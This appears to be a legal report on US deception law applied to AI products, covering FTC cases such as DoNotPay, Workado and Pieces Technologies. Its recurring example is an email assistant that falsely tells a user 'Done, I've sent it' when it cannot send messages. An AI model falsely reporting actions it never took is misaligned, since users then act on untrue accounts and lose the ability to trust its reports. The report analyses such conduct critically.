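# When an AI Assistant's False Claims About Itself Become Legally Deceptive

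## How the law decides that a claim about a product is deceptive

The main federal law against deceiving consumers in the United States is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and every state has a similar consumer protection law. These laws use general terms, and most predate AI assistants by decades. Regulators now apply them to capability misstatements, meaning false or unsupported statements about what an AI product can do, how well it does it, or what features it has. DiResta (2025), in *FTC Evaluating Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*, quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson arguing that for now the agency should enforce existing law against conduct involving AI "no differently than when it does not".

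Suppose a company sells an AI email assistant and promises on its website that the assistant will "handle your inbox". A subscriber asks it to tell a client that tomorrow's meeting has moved. The assistant replies, "Done, I've sent it." But the product can only read and draft messages, not send them, so the client turns up at the old time.

People at the company chose the words on the website, so those words are a marketing claim, a term that also covers advertisements, product names and sales pitches. "Done, I've sent it" is a self-description, meaning a statement about the product that a language model generates during a conversation, without anyone at the company choosing the words. It is also a hallucination, a falsehood that a model generates as though it were fact. A self-description can count against the company only if a court treats the assistant's words as the company's own, a step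 called attribution. This report discusses attribution later, with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, and assumes it until then.

### The three elements

The FTC set out its test for deception in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to a congressional committee that summarized several decades of decided cases. The test has three parts. First, the company must have made a representation, left something out or followed some practice that is likely to mislead. Second, the Commission judges this from the viewpoint of a reasonable consumer. Third, the point at issue must be material, which means likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product. Two commissioners dissented in 1983, but the agency was applying the same test to AI systems in July 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026).

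A representation can be express or implied. "Done, I've sent it" is an express false statement if the email was never sent. "Handle your inbox" is vaguer, and its meaning depends largely on how people understand it. Silence can also be deceptive. In the FTC's view, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for the purpose for which the company sells it, so failing to disclose that it is unfit is a deceptive omission. This arguably lets a regulator act on the unsent email without relying on the assistant's words, because the company sold a tool for managing email and did not warn buyers that the tool produces false confirmations. On that theory, the fault lies in what people at the company left out, and the question of attribution hardly arises.

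The Commission considers how a reasonable consumer, meaning an ordinary member of the audience, would understand a claim. A foolish misreading by a few people does not make the claim deceptive. In a 1963 decision, the Commission gave the example that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who makes it in America and sells it under that name is not legally deceiving them. An interpretation can still be reasonable if most consumers do not share it, and a practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". If a phrase has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Some buyers of the email assistant will take "handle" to mean sorting and drafting, but if a significant minority reasonably take it to include sending, the company could be liable for that meaning.

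When a company aims a product at a particular group, the Commission judges claims about it from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. It would consider what doctors know when reading an advertisement aimed at them, and the hopes of terminally ill people when reading an offer of a cure. Software engineers may know that email assistants often lack permission to send messages, so the Commission would interpret claims about an email tool for them differently from claims about one for retired people.

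Materiality is easy to show in the example. A buyer choosing between email assistants would care whether one can send email. The subscriber who read "Done, I've sent it" had already paid, so the sentence could not have influenced her purchase, but the FTC also counts conduct after the sale. The false confirmation led her to do nothing when she would otherwise have written to the client herself. The FTC cites a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate oil filter installation instructions that reached people who already owned the car. Conduct after the sale matters for self-descriptions generally because most of them reach existing customers.

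### Net impression

The Commission judges a communication by its net impression, which is the message a reasonable consumer takes from the whole, so a company can deceive consumers even if every sentence is true.

The Ninth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006) involved about 4.4 million offers of internet access that a group of related companies mailed to individuals and small businesses between January 1999 and mid-2000. Each mailing contained a cheque, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that resembled an invoice, with columns for "invoice number" and "discount taken". Small print on the back disclosed that anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay a monthly fee. At least 225,000 recipients cashed or deposited it, and the companies then added $19.95 or $29.95 a month to these customers' telephone bills. Fewer than one percent of them ever logged on.

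The defendants argued that the small print protected them, but the appeals court disagreed and upheld judgment against them without a trial on liability. The front of the mailing looked like a refund that settled some small debt, and true statements on the back did not undo that impression. The largest of the companies had commissioned a survey in which 87.9 percent of 256 participants who read the back understood the terms, but this showed only that people can understand fine print once somebody has pointed them to it. The great majority of recipients did not cash the cheque, and only about one mailing in twenty produced a customer, but the judges would not accept that all 225,000 customers had acted unreasonably.

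A sentence deep in the email company's terms of service saying that the assistant cannot send messages would also not cure a home page that suggests the opposite. A correction on the set-up screen might come too late, because the FTC may find a violation where the first contact with a buyer was deceptive, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. But disclosure can work. The Commission held that the body text of one contest advertisement cured its misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text. To be effective, a correction has to reach the people who formed the false belief before they act on it.

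A permanent notice under the chat window that the assistant makes mistakes is a harder disclaimer to assess. It is always visible, so the fine-print cases do not settle whether it is adequate, but it gives the subscriber no information about sending email in particular. *Walters v. OpenAI* and the Italian DeepSeek case, discussed later, deal with how much legal effect such a warning has.

### Implied claims and the cheese case

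"Handle your inbox" may imply that an assistant sends email, though it doesn't say so. The leading decision on how to identify implied claims is the Seventh Circuit's *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992). In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing sales of Kraft Singles, its processed cheese slices, to cheaper imitations. It responded with advertisements stressing that each slice was made with five ounces of milk and linking the milk to the calcium children need. The milk claim was true, but about 30 percent of the milk's calcium was lost in processing, and most imitation slices had about as much calcium as Singles. The FTC charged Kraft with falsely implying that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than most imitations.

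The commissioners found these claims by looking at the advertisements. In one television spot, they pointed to the repeated "five ounces", the word "so" that joined the milk to the calcium, and the picture of milk rising to a five-ounce mark on a glass. Kraft had changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces" and later added small type giving the true figure of 70 percent, but the commissioners still found the advertisements deceptive. A second set of advertisements, showing a school class having its picture taken, made no comparison with imitation slices, and the commissioners declined to infer one.

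Kraft's main objection was that five commissioners, most of them lawyers, are badly placed to know what ordinary shoppers infer, so the FTC should have to prove implied claims with surveys. The Seventh Circuit thought this a strong argument as policy but rejected it as law. Implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and the Commission may rely on its own reading so long as the claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". In a submission to the FTC about AI marketing, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) argues from *Kraft* that the agency must bring outside evidence, such as surveys or consumer testimony, when the implied claim is less evident.

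Whether the FTC should commission a survey would then depend largely on the rest of the email company's website. If "handle your inbox" appeared above an animation of messages flying out to their recipients, the FTC could probably find the claim about sending just by examining the page, much as it did with the glass of milk. If the words stood alone, a survey would be wise.

Kraft also argued that the claim was not material. It said the right question was whether shoppers would behave differently on learning that a slice had 70 rather than 100 percent of the calcium in the milk, and it produced a survey in which only 1.7 percent of respondents said they would stop buying. The court gave more weight to other evidence, including Kraft surveys in which 71 percent of respondents rated calcium an extremely or very important factor in buying Singles. Kraft had also kept running the advertisements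 after warnings from a television network, its own advertising agency, a consumer group and two government offices, and an executive had recommended leaving the copy unchanged because sales were growing. The judges thought it fair to infer that Kraft believed the claim helped sell Singles.

The Commission often needs no such evidence, because it may presume that a claim is material if it is express, if it is implied and the seller intended to make it, or if it significantly involves health, safety or other matters of concern to reasonable consumers. These presumptions fit marketing claims better than an assistant's claims about itself. The Commission justifies the presumption for express claims by citing the Supreme Court's remark that a business willing to pay for advertising presumably believes consumers are interested in what the advertising contains. That reasoning does not apply to "Done,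 I've sent it", which is an express claim but not one that anybody decided to pay for. A regulator would do better to rely on the Commission's separate point that information about a product's central characteristics, including its purpose and efficacy, is presumptively material. For an email assistant, whether an email has gone out surely counts as such information.

### Substantiation, puffery and intent

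Under the rule of substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC reasons that such a claim usually implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, so an advertiser without them creates a false impression, and can break the law, even if the claim later turns out to be true. Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising* (2011) traces the rule through decisions of the 1970s, including one in which the Commission held that a product claim carries an assurance that it is more than "mere surmise or wishful thinking". The standard is flexible, but when an advertisement refers to a particular level of support, as in "tests prove", the company needs at least that level. If the email company advertised that its assistant "correctly handles 98 percent of messages", the FTC could ask to see the test.

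The duty of substantiation is hard to apply to an assistant's claims about itself. It requires a company to have evidence before making a claim, but the company does not know what its model will generate until the model has generated it. The nearest equivalent would be to test, before release, how often the assistant has done what it says it has done. A company that had never checked would have little evidence to offer if a regulator asked for its basis for letting the product make such claims.

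The main defence is puffery, which is praise too vague to test or rely on. The law does not treat it as a factual claim, and the FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. "The friendliest assistant you'll ever meet" is safe. Sayyed puts several real AI slogans in this category, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". But context can turn a boast into a factual claim. When a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", the Commission rejected the puffery defence because the phrase appeared alongside grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. "Handle your inbox" falls somewhere between praise and a factual claim about what the product does. An assistant's statement about its own actions, such as "Done, I've sent it", cannot be puffery, because anyone can check the outbox.

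Section 5 does not require intent. The Ninth Circuit treated good or bad faith as immaterial to liability in *Cyberspace.com*, and Sayyed, who objects to much else in the FTC's current approach to AI, agrees that the irrelevance of motive is "well settled". By contrast, *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) describes fraud under the common law, the older body of judge-made rules, as a remedy against a seller who intentionally misled a buyer. This difference matters a great deal for AI because a machine may have no intentions. A subscriber suing for fraud over the unsent email would have to show that someone intended to deceive, presumably an employee who knew about the false confirmations and let them continue. The FTC does not have to decide whether a language model can lie, since its case depends on how the words affect a reasonable consumer.

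State of mind still matters for the people behind the company. In *Cyberspace.com* the court held Ian Eisenberg, one of the founders, personally liable because he controlled the businesses and knew that the mailing misled people, or was at least recklessly indifferent to the truth. He had reviewed some of the cheques, and his billing manager had told him repeatedly that many customers did not know they were customers. An executive who had read many complaints about emails that never went out would be in a similar position.

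### Who can sue, and for what

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement that governs the company's future conduct, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. Getting money from defendants has become harder. In *Cyberspace.com*, the trial court had awarded $17,676,897 for consumers in a suit under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows the agency to seek a permanent injunction. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes section 13(b) as the FTC's primary means of obtaining money for first-time violations. The Supreme Court closed that route in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), where a lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the power to seek an injunction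 does not include the power to seek restitution or to strip a defendant of its profits.

Section 19 of the Act still allows redress for consumers, but in an ordinary deception case the FTC must first complete its administrative process and obtain a final order to stop the conduct. It must also show that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent", a higher bar than deception alone. TechFreedom's *Letter to Sens Cantwell and Wicker re 13b Reform* (2021), from a technology policy group that favours the restriction, defends that bar on the ground that "unfair or deceptive" is too vague to give companies fair notice before they have to pay. The FTC can therefore establish deception without proving blame, but it must prove a kind of blame to obtain money. This could be a serious obstacle if the company did not foresee a hallucination, but much less of one if the company knew about it and ignored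 it.

Civil penalties, which go to the government, are available in narrower circumstances, chiefly when a company breaches an existing FTC order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) sets the maximum at $53,088 per violation for penalties assessed after 17 January 2025. Agencies normally raise such amounts each year with inflation, but there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026, as the Federal Maritime Commission explained in the Federal Register (2026) when it kept its own penalties at the 2025 level. The FTC's figure was unchanged in mid-July 2026. Each violation of an order is a separate offence, and Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* notes that each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as one. If the email company were under an order not to misrepresent what its assistant does, and a court counted every false confirmation separately,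 the theoretical maximum penalty for 10,000 of them would be about $531 million.

The FTC can also seek penalties for knowing violations of its specific rules and of some other statutes, so it has good reason to add one of these to a deception case. DiResta gives the example of Cleo AI, which offers cash advances in amounts that an AI system helps to set. In March 2025, the company agreed to pay $17 million over allegedly misleading promises about those advances. The FTC had charged it under both section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a statute on internet subscriptions that National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists among those that carry penalties. The FTC could not use that statute against a free assistant with no subscription to cancel.

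State attorneys general enforce their own statutes, and *AMG* interpreted only the federal Act, so it does not bind them. Depending on the state, they can seek injunctions, penalties and restitution. The state test for deception is close to the federal one. Dickinson describes the state statutes as prohibiting material misrepresentations likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Section 5 does not displace these statutes. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) cites the long-standing view that state deception laws are valid unless they conflict with federal law so sharply that the two cannot coexist. The FTC and several states can therefore take action against a company over the same statement.

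Private individuals cannot sue under section 5, but many state statutes let them sue, often only if they can show a loss. Someone who has paid $20 a month for an email assistant will rarely find an individual suit worth the cost, so class actions matter. Competitors can sue under the federal Lanham Act. The Seventh Circuit noted in *Kraft* that courts generally do require surveys or similar proof of an implied claim in Lanham Act cases. Dickinson thinks the threat of private litigation and sellers' concern for their reputations together deter deception more than government enforcement does.

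The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division, which usually acts on a competitor's complaint. The Division asks the advertiser to substantiate its claim and recommends changes if the support falls short. Compliance is voluntary, but the Division can refer a company to the FTC if it refuses. *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, from the Division's parent body, BBB National Programs, presents the 1983 test as guidance for advertisers. A rival of the email company could challenge "handle your inbox" before the Division for much less than a lawsuit would cost. It would struggle to challenge "Done, I've sent it", because that statement appeared once, in one subscriber's conversation, and a competitor is unlikely to have seen it.

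## DoNotPay and Air AI: software sold as a substitute for skilled people

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, three concerned business-opportunity schemes, which sell people a supposed way to make money. The other two were against DoNotPay, which sold an online legal service, and Rytr, which sold a writing tool. The FTC based its case against DoNotPay on the company's own marketing claims, and the case shows how the substantiation rule applies when a company advertises software as a replacement for a professional.

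### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a general membership that covered consumer chores, such as claiming rebates, and legal work, such as demand letters, divorce settlements and small claims suits. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company advertised the service as "the world's first robot lawyer", able to sue anyone "at the press of a button". It promised "perfectly valid" legal documents and an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to the customer's case. Its website also quoted the Los Angeles Times as calling the robot lawyer's abilities "astonishingly similar" to those of human lawyers, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site that the newspaper runs for young people.

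The FTC described a much more limited product. When a customer wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident. It then invited further questions or concerns, but replied to anything the customer typed with the same irrelevant message about personal details. It produced a half-page letter containing the customer's phrase, a demand for money and a warning that failure to settle could be costly. The service combined OpenAI's ChatGPT with other language software, none of which was trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law. DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so.

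DoNotPay's web pages also showed pictures of the chatbot in use, with lines such as "I can file court filing forms for you." These lines were marketing claims rather than self-descriptions, because people at DoNotPay had put them on a page meant to attract customers.

### Why "robot lawyer" needed evidence

The FTC read DoNotPay's marketing as a whole and found an implied claim that the service "operates like a human lawyer". It did not rely only on the nickname "robot lawyer", which by itself sounds like puffery, much like Sayyed's example "Like an expert in your pocket". The FTC broke the implied claim down into particular tasks: applying the relevant law to a subscriber's own facts, using legal expertise to avoid complications such as filing deadlines and limits on compensation, and finding legal violations on a business's website and advising how to fix them. A lawyer can check whether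 software does each of these things, for example by seeing whether a demand letter takes account of the deadline for suing.

The FTC charged that this claim was false or that DoNotPay lacked adequate support for it at the time. Under the second theory, the agency did not have to prove that the software was worse than a lawyer. A separate count alleged that DoNotPay made false claims about specific features. The company had advertised a tool that would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, and the FTC alleged that no such analysis took place. DoNotPay had also listed a residential lease and a non-compete agreement among the documents members could generate, at times when neither was available.

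The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which settled the case, indicates what evidence would have sufficed. It requires tests, research or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the work objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as reliable. The order sets no pass mark or sample size. In a good study of demand letters, the software and practising lawyers might work from the same client stories, and other lawyers would then grade the letters without knowing who or what had written them. Testing would have to cover each kind of work advertised, since good results on parking tickets are weak evidence of good results on custody agreements. DoNotPay had claimed to cover two hundred areas of law, so testing the full claim would have been very expensive.

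DoNotPay would have needed less evidence for a narrower claim. To say that its software "drafts a demand letter from your answers," it would have needed evidence only that the software does this. Andrew Ferguson, then one of the five FTC commissioners, voted for the case. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he added that he doubted the public would benefit from aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly against a company that honestly advertised a system offering "something less" than accurate legal advice.

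Roughly, a claim would have been puffery if no test result could prove it wrong. "The most fun you'll have fighting a parking ticket" qualifies. "The world's first robot lawyer" might also qualify if it appeared beside a cartoon robot and a plain description of a form-filling service. But it appeared alongside "ironclad" letters and a comparison with human lawyers, so it was much more likely to be read as a description of the product, as "electronic miracle" was in the antenna case.

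Some evidence also suggested that DoNotPay thought the slogan worked. The FTC alleged that in January 2022 the chief executive promised the State Bar of California, which was investigating the company for practising law without authority, to stop calling the service the world's first robot lawyer. The slogan was still in Apple's and Google's app stores in November 2023. This supports the same inference of materiality as in *Kraft*, but no court decided the point because DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

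### What the settlement requires

The FTC approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, about a year's fees from 900 general members. The company also had to email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 to explain that the FTC considered some of its advertising false and insufficiently supported.

For 20 years, the FTC's order bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer, or making any other claim about its performance, without adequate evidence. The order covers any internet service through which DoNotPay purports to do professional work, including accounting, medicine and translation. The company must also keep the evidence for each claim, and any tests or complaints that cast doubt on it, for five years after last making the claim. It therefore can't easily discard an unfavourable test and advertise a favourable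 one.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked for further requirements, including disclaimers about possible errors in the legal advice, an explanation of how the AI works, and audits before and after release. The FTC (2025) declined, reasoning that requiring DoNotPay to have evidence before making a claim was enough to address the conduct in the complaint. The order therefore did not prevent DoNotPay from offering an untested legal chatbot, as long as it stopped making claims that only testing could support.

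It is less clear whether the order covers what the chatbot tells existing subscribers about itself. The restrictions apply to representations made "in connection with the advertising, promotion, offering for sale, or sale" of the service. If the chatbot told a paying member that it had checked her contract as a lawyer would, the FTC would have to attribute the statement to DoNotPay and then argue that a message sent during a subscription was made in connection with selling the service. The second argument is plausible because members decide every two months whether to keep paying, but DoNotPay could reasonably contest it.

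### Air AI and the promise of income

Air AI sold businesses "conversational AI", software that was supposed to talk to customers in place of human staff. In August 2025, the FTC sued the company, five related companies and their owners (FTC, 2025). Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New "AI Washing" Case* says the alleged claims about replacing human sales representatives overstated both the tools' abilities and their availability. ("AI washing", by analogy with greenwashing, means making unfounded claims about AI in a product.) Air AI sold the software with business coaching, an "Access Card" for support services, and licences to resell its services. It allegedly told buyers that they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars.

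Air AI's claim that its software could do a salesperson's job made its earnings claims more believable, because such software might plausibly pay for itself. The FTC charged the performance claims under its Telemarketing Sales Rule, which forbids misrepresenting the central characteristics of what a telemarketer sells, and some of the earnings claims under its Business Opportunity Rule. When a company breaks one of these rules, the agency can go straight to federal court to seek redress for consumers. It could not do so against DoNotPay because that complaint alleged only a breach of section 5.

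Air AI settled in March 2026, according to MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026). The proposed order, which needed a judge's signature to take effect, set a judgment of $18 million but suspended all but $50,000 because the defendants could not pay. It would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any product they sell. The $18 million covered alleged lies about earnings and refunds as well as software, so it is a poor guide to what a false capability claim would cost on its own.

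The FTC's case against Growth Cave, which it resolved in January 2026, is a more concrete example of software failing to replace human work. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) recounts the company's claim that its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. According to the FTC, customers still had to upload their advertisements, set appointments and enter the messages that went to potential clients. A regulator can test a claim like this by listing the steps in the job and checking which ones the customer still has to do, which is much easier than comparing the quality of a chatbot's legal work with a lawyer's.

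### Rytr and the change of administration

Lina Khan chaired the FTC when it announced Operation AI Comply. Ferguson replaced her in January 2025 under President Trump, and the agency kept bringing cases about false capability claims. In May and June 2025 it settled the three business-opportunity cases from Khan's sweep, using language close to that of the later Growth Cave order. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen AI-washing cases between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses, so the typical recent victim has been a small firm or an aspiring entrepreneur.

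The new leadership did reverse the case against Rytr, whose writing tool had more than 40 functions, including one that generated product reviews from a few keywords. The FTC under Khan alleged that these reviews contained specific details unrelated to the user's input, so anyone who posted one would almost certainly deceive readers. It charged Rytr with an unfair practice and with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory that makes a supplier liable for equipping others to mislead the public. The commissioners split three to two, and Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* notes that this was the only case in the sweep without a unanimous vote. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews.

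In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, Ferguson and the one other commissioner then voting cancelled Rytr's. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes three situations in which a supplier may be liable for its customers' deception:

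- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break section 5.

The two commissioners found none of these in the complaint. Rytr had not written anyone's marketing, and an honest customer could use the tool to draft a truthful review. The complaint noted that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but did not allege that anyone had published one or that Rytr knew of any deceptive use. The commissioners thought the unfairness charge failed because the complaint showed no likely injury to consumers and gave no weight to the tool's benefits.

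Ferguson (2024) had made the central argument in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, when the FTC first brought the case. If a tool is unlawful because somebody could use it to deceive, he wrote, then so are pencils, printers and word processors. The comparison slightly favors Rytr, since a pencil doesn't add invented details to a review. But Ferguson answered that a user can correct a draft before posting it, and the FTC had not identified any published review that misled anyone.

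DoNotPay allegedly misled its own customers about its product. Nobody accused Rytr of misdescribing its tool, and any deception would have come from its customers and harmed other people. The cancellation order cites DoNotPay as an example of the cases the FTC will continue to bring, and it gives AI companies little protection against liability for what their assistants say about themselves. When an email assistant falsely reports that it has sent a message, it misleads the user directly, and the harm doesn't depend on a dishonest customer. If a court attributes the assistant's words to the company, the case looks much more like DoNotPay's than Rytr's.

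### Cox Media Group and a capability that did not exist

Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold small businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening". They claimed that its AI picked up relevant conversations through people's smart devices and used them to target advertisements in a chosen area. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the firms bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, $880,000 of it from Cox, and the orders became final on 26 August 2026, as the trade news site PPC Land reported. The regulator needs no expert comparison or accuracy test in a case like this, because it only has to find out what the customers received.

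The firms also claimed that the people whose devices were listening had opted in. The FTC rejected this because those people had only accepted apps' terms of service. It added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without adequate consent would itself have violated section 5.

MindSift and 1010 Digital Works faced a second count for giving Cox the means to deceive its customers. The same theory had failed against Rytr, but these two firms had supplied misleading marketing materials and sales pitches, and DLA Piper considers liability for that a traditional use of the theory. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that licenses a model to other companies. If it gave the seller of an email assistant promotional text stating that the assistant sends messages, and the assistant could only draft them, the developer could be liable to the FTC even if it never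 dealt with a subscriber.

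## Workado and Pieces Technologies: accuracy figures that could not be supported

Workado, an Arizona company that settled with the FTC in 2025, sold software for detecting AI-written text. Its main advertising claim was that the software was 98 percent accurate. Unlike DoNotPay, which had tested very little of what it advertised, Workado had a test behind that claim. But the test used research abstracts, and the company promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. In 2024, Pieces Technologies settled with the Texas attorney general over its hospital software, for which it had claimed an error rate so low that confirming it would take hundreds of thousands of checks.

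A precise figure is hard to defend as puffery because anyone with suitable data can test it. A buyer who reads "98.3%" will also reasonably assume that the company measured the product on the advertised task.

### Workado's borrowed score

Workado, then called Content at Scale AI, offered limited free use of its AI detector from November 2022, and sold unlimited use for $49 a month between September 2023 and August 2024. The software highlighted each sentence of a user's text in red, orange or green according to how likely it was to be AI-generated. The company said the detector could "predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated", including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

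According to the FTC, Workado had neither built nor trained the model behind the detector. Two students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students' project page on Hugging Face, reports 98.2 percent accuracy on abstracts, so Workado's figure was roughly true of abstracts. But the students had also published test results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written text. Workado ran no tests of its own on the kind of writing its customers submitted.

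The FTC's own description of the lower figure was imprecise. Its press release called 53 percent the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* quotes Chris Mufarrige, director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, as saying that the product did "no better than a coin toss". But in the complaint, 53.2 percent is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, and it doesn't measure how the model handled human writing. If that figure and the 74.5 percent came from the same test, with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model must have correctly identified about 96 percent of the human text, compared with about half for a coin toss.

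This doesn't support Workado's claim, because 74.5 percent is still far below 98. But it means the detector's accuracy depended heavily on who was using it. On these numbers, almost half of a marketer's AI-generated drafts would have passed as human, while a writer checking her own work would rarely have seen a false alarm.

The complaint's single count alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or lacked support when Workado made it. The commissioners approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. Workado paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. For 20 years, it may make claims about how well any of its products detect AI-generated content only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement.

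The FTC's order is unusually specific about the records Workado must keep for any test it relies on. Workado must record where the test data came from, how much of it fell into each category, and what the company did to keep training data out of the test. It must also keep any documents explaining why the test data suited the product's expected uses. For the 98 percent claim, such a document would have had to explain why a test on research abstracts was a fair measure of accuracy on advertising copy.

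The two advocacy groups that had commented on the DoNotPay settlement asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one of them wanted Workado to publish its detector's accuracy. The agency declined, though it noted that independent testing could count as evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a requirement to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order omits it. Customers may therefore have no way to find out what evidence supports Workado's next accuracy figure.

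### Pieces and the "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces, based in Dallas, sold hospitals a generative AI product that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment from their electronic records. Doctors, nurses and case managers use the summaries when they hand patients over to colleagues or plan discharges, so an invented diagnosis could affect someone's care.

Pieces Technologies advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same rate. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). The state's investigation found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. The press release did not include an error rate calculated by the state.

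Paxton's office relied on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices–Consumer Protection Act. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* notes that it did so even though Pieces marketed to other organizations and not to the public. A hospital is a more expert buyer than a DoNotPay subscriber, and under the federal test that expertise would affect how a regulator reads the claim. But medical expertise is little help in evaluating a vendor's private statistic, because even a chief medical officer cannot tell from an advertisement which software mistakes the vendor counted.

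Texas and Pieces settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, which Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58* describes as a written undertaking that the state files with a district court for approval. Pieces must define the accuracy metrics it advertises, disclose how its products could cause harm, and make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on the summaries. The settlement included no fine, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes.

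Pieces denied wrongdoing and publicly disputed the state's account, and no court decided whether the figure was wrong. In a statement reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It added that the agreement did not mention safety and dealt only with how the company reported hallucinations under its own severity scale. The agreement expires after five years, and Pieces can ask the state to end it after one.

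Pieces also argued that no industry-wide scale existed for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. That seems to have been true, and it is a fair answer to any charge that the company departed from a standard. But it also strengthens the case for making Pieces explain its classifications, because without a common scale a hospital cannot know what "severe" means unless the vendor says. Abridge, another company that uses AI to write clinical notes, has internal guidelines that sort unsupported statements into major, moderate and minimal severity. A "major" error at Abridge might not count as "severe" at Pieces, so a hospital could not safely compare the two companies' rates. Two years after the settlement, *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, 2026) still described structured methods for assessing the risks of such summaries as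 limited.

### How a true figure can mislead

Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in a press release that its software had written a million summaries with a "hallucination rate of <.001". The release also gave a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1 percent. Both figures equal 1 in 1,000, but the first appears to cover every hallucination and the second only severe ones. The rate in the Texas case, below 0.001 percent, is a hundred times lower than either. The product may have improved that much, since the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly. But a hospital buyer who saw ".001" in one document and ".001%" in another could easily have missed the difference.

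The company counted errors per summary, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one. By August 2023 it had produced about 14 summaries for each patient. At 1 severe error per 1,000 summaries, roughly 1 patient in 72 would have had a severe error in their file, if each error affected a different patient. Counting errors per statement would give the same product a lower error rate, because each summary contains many statements, most of them correct.

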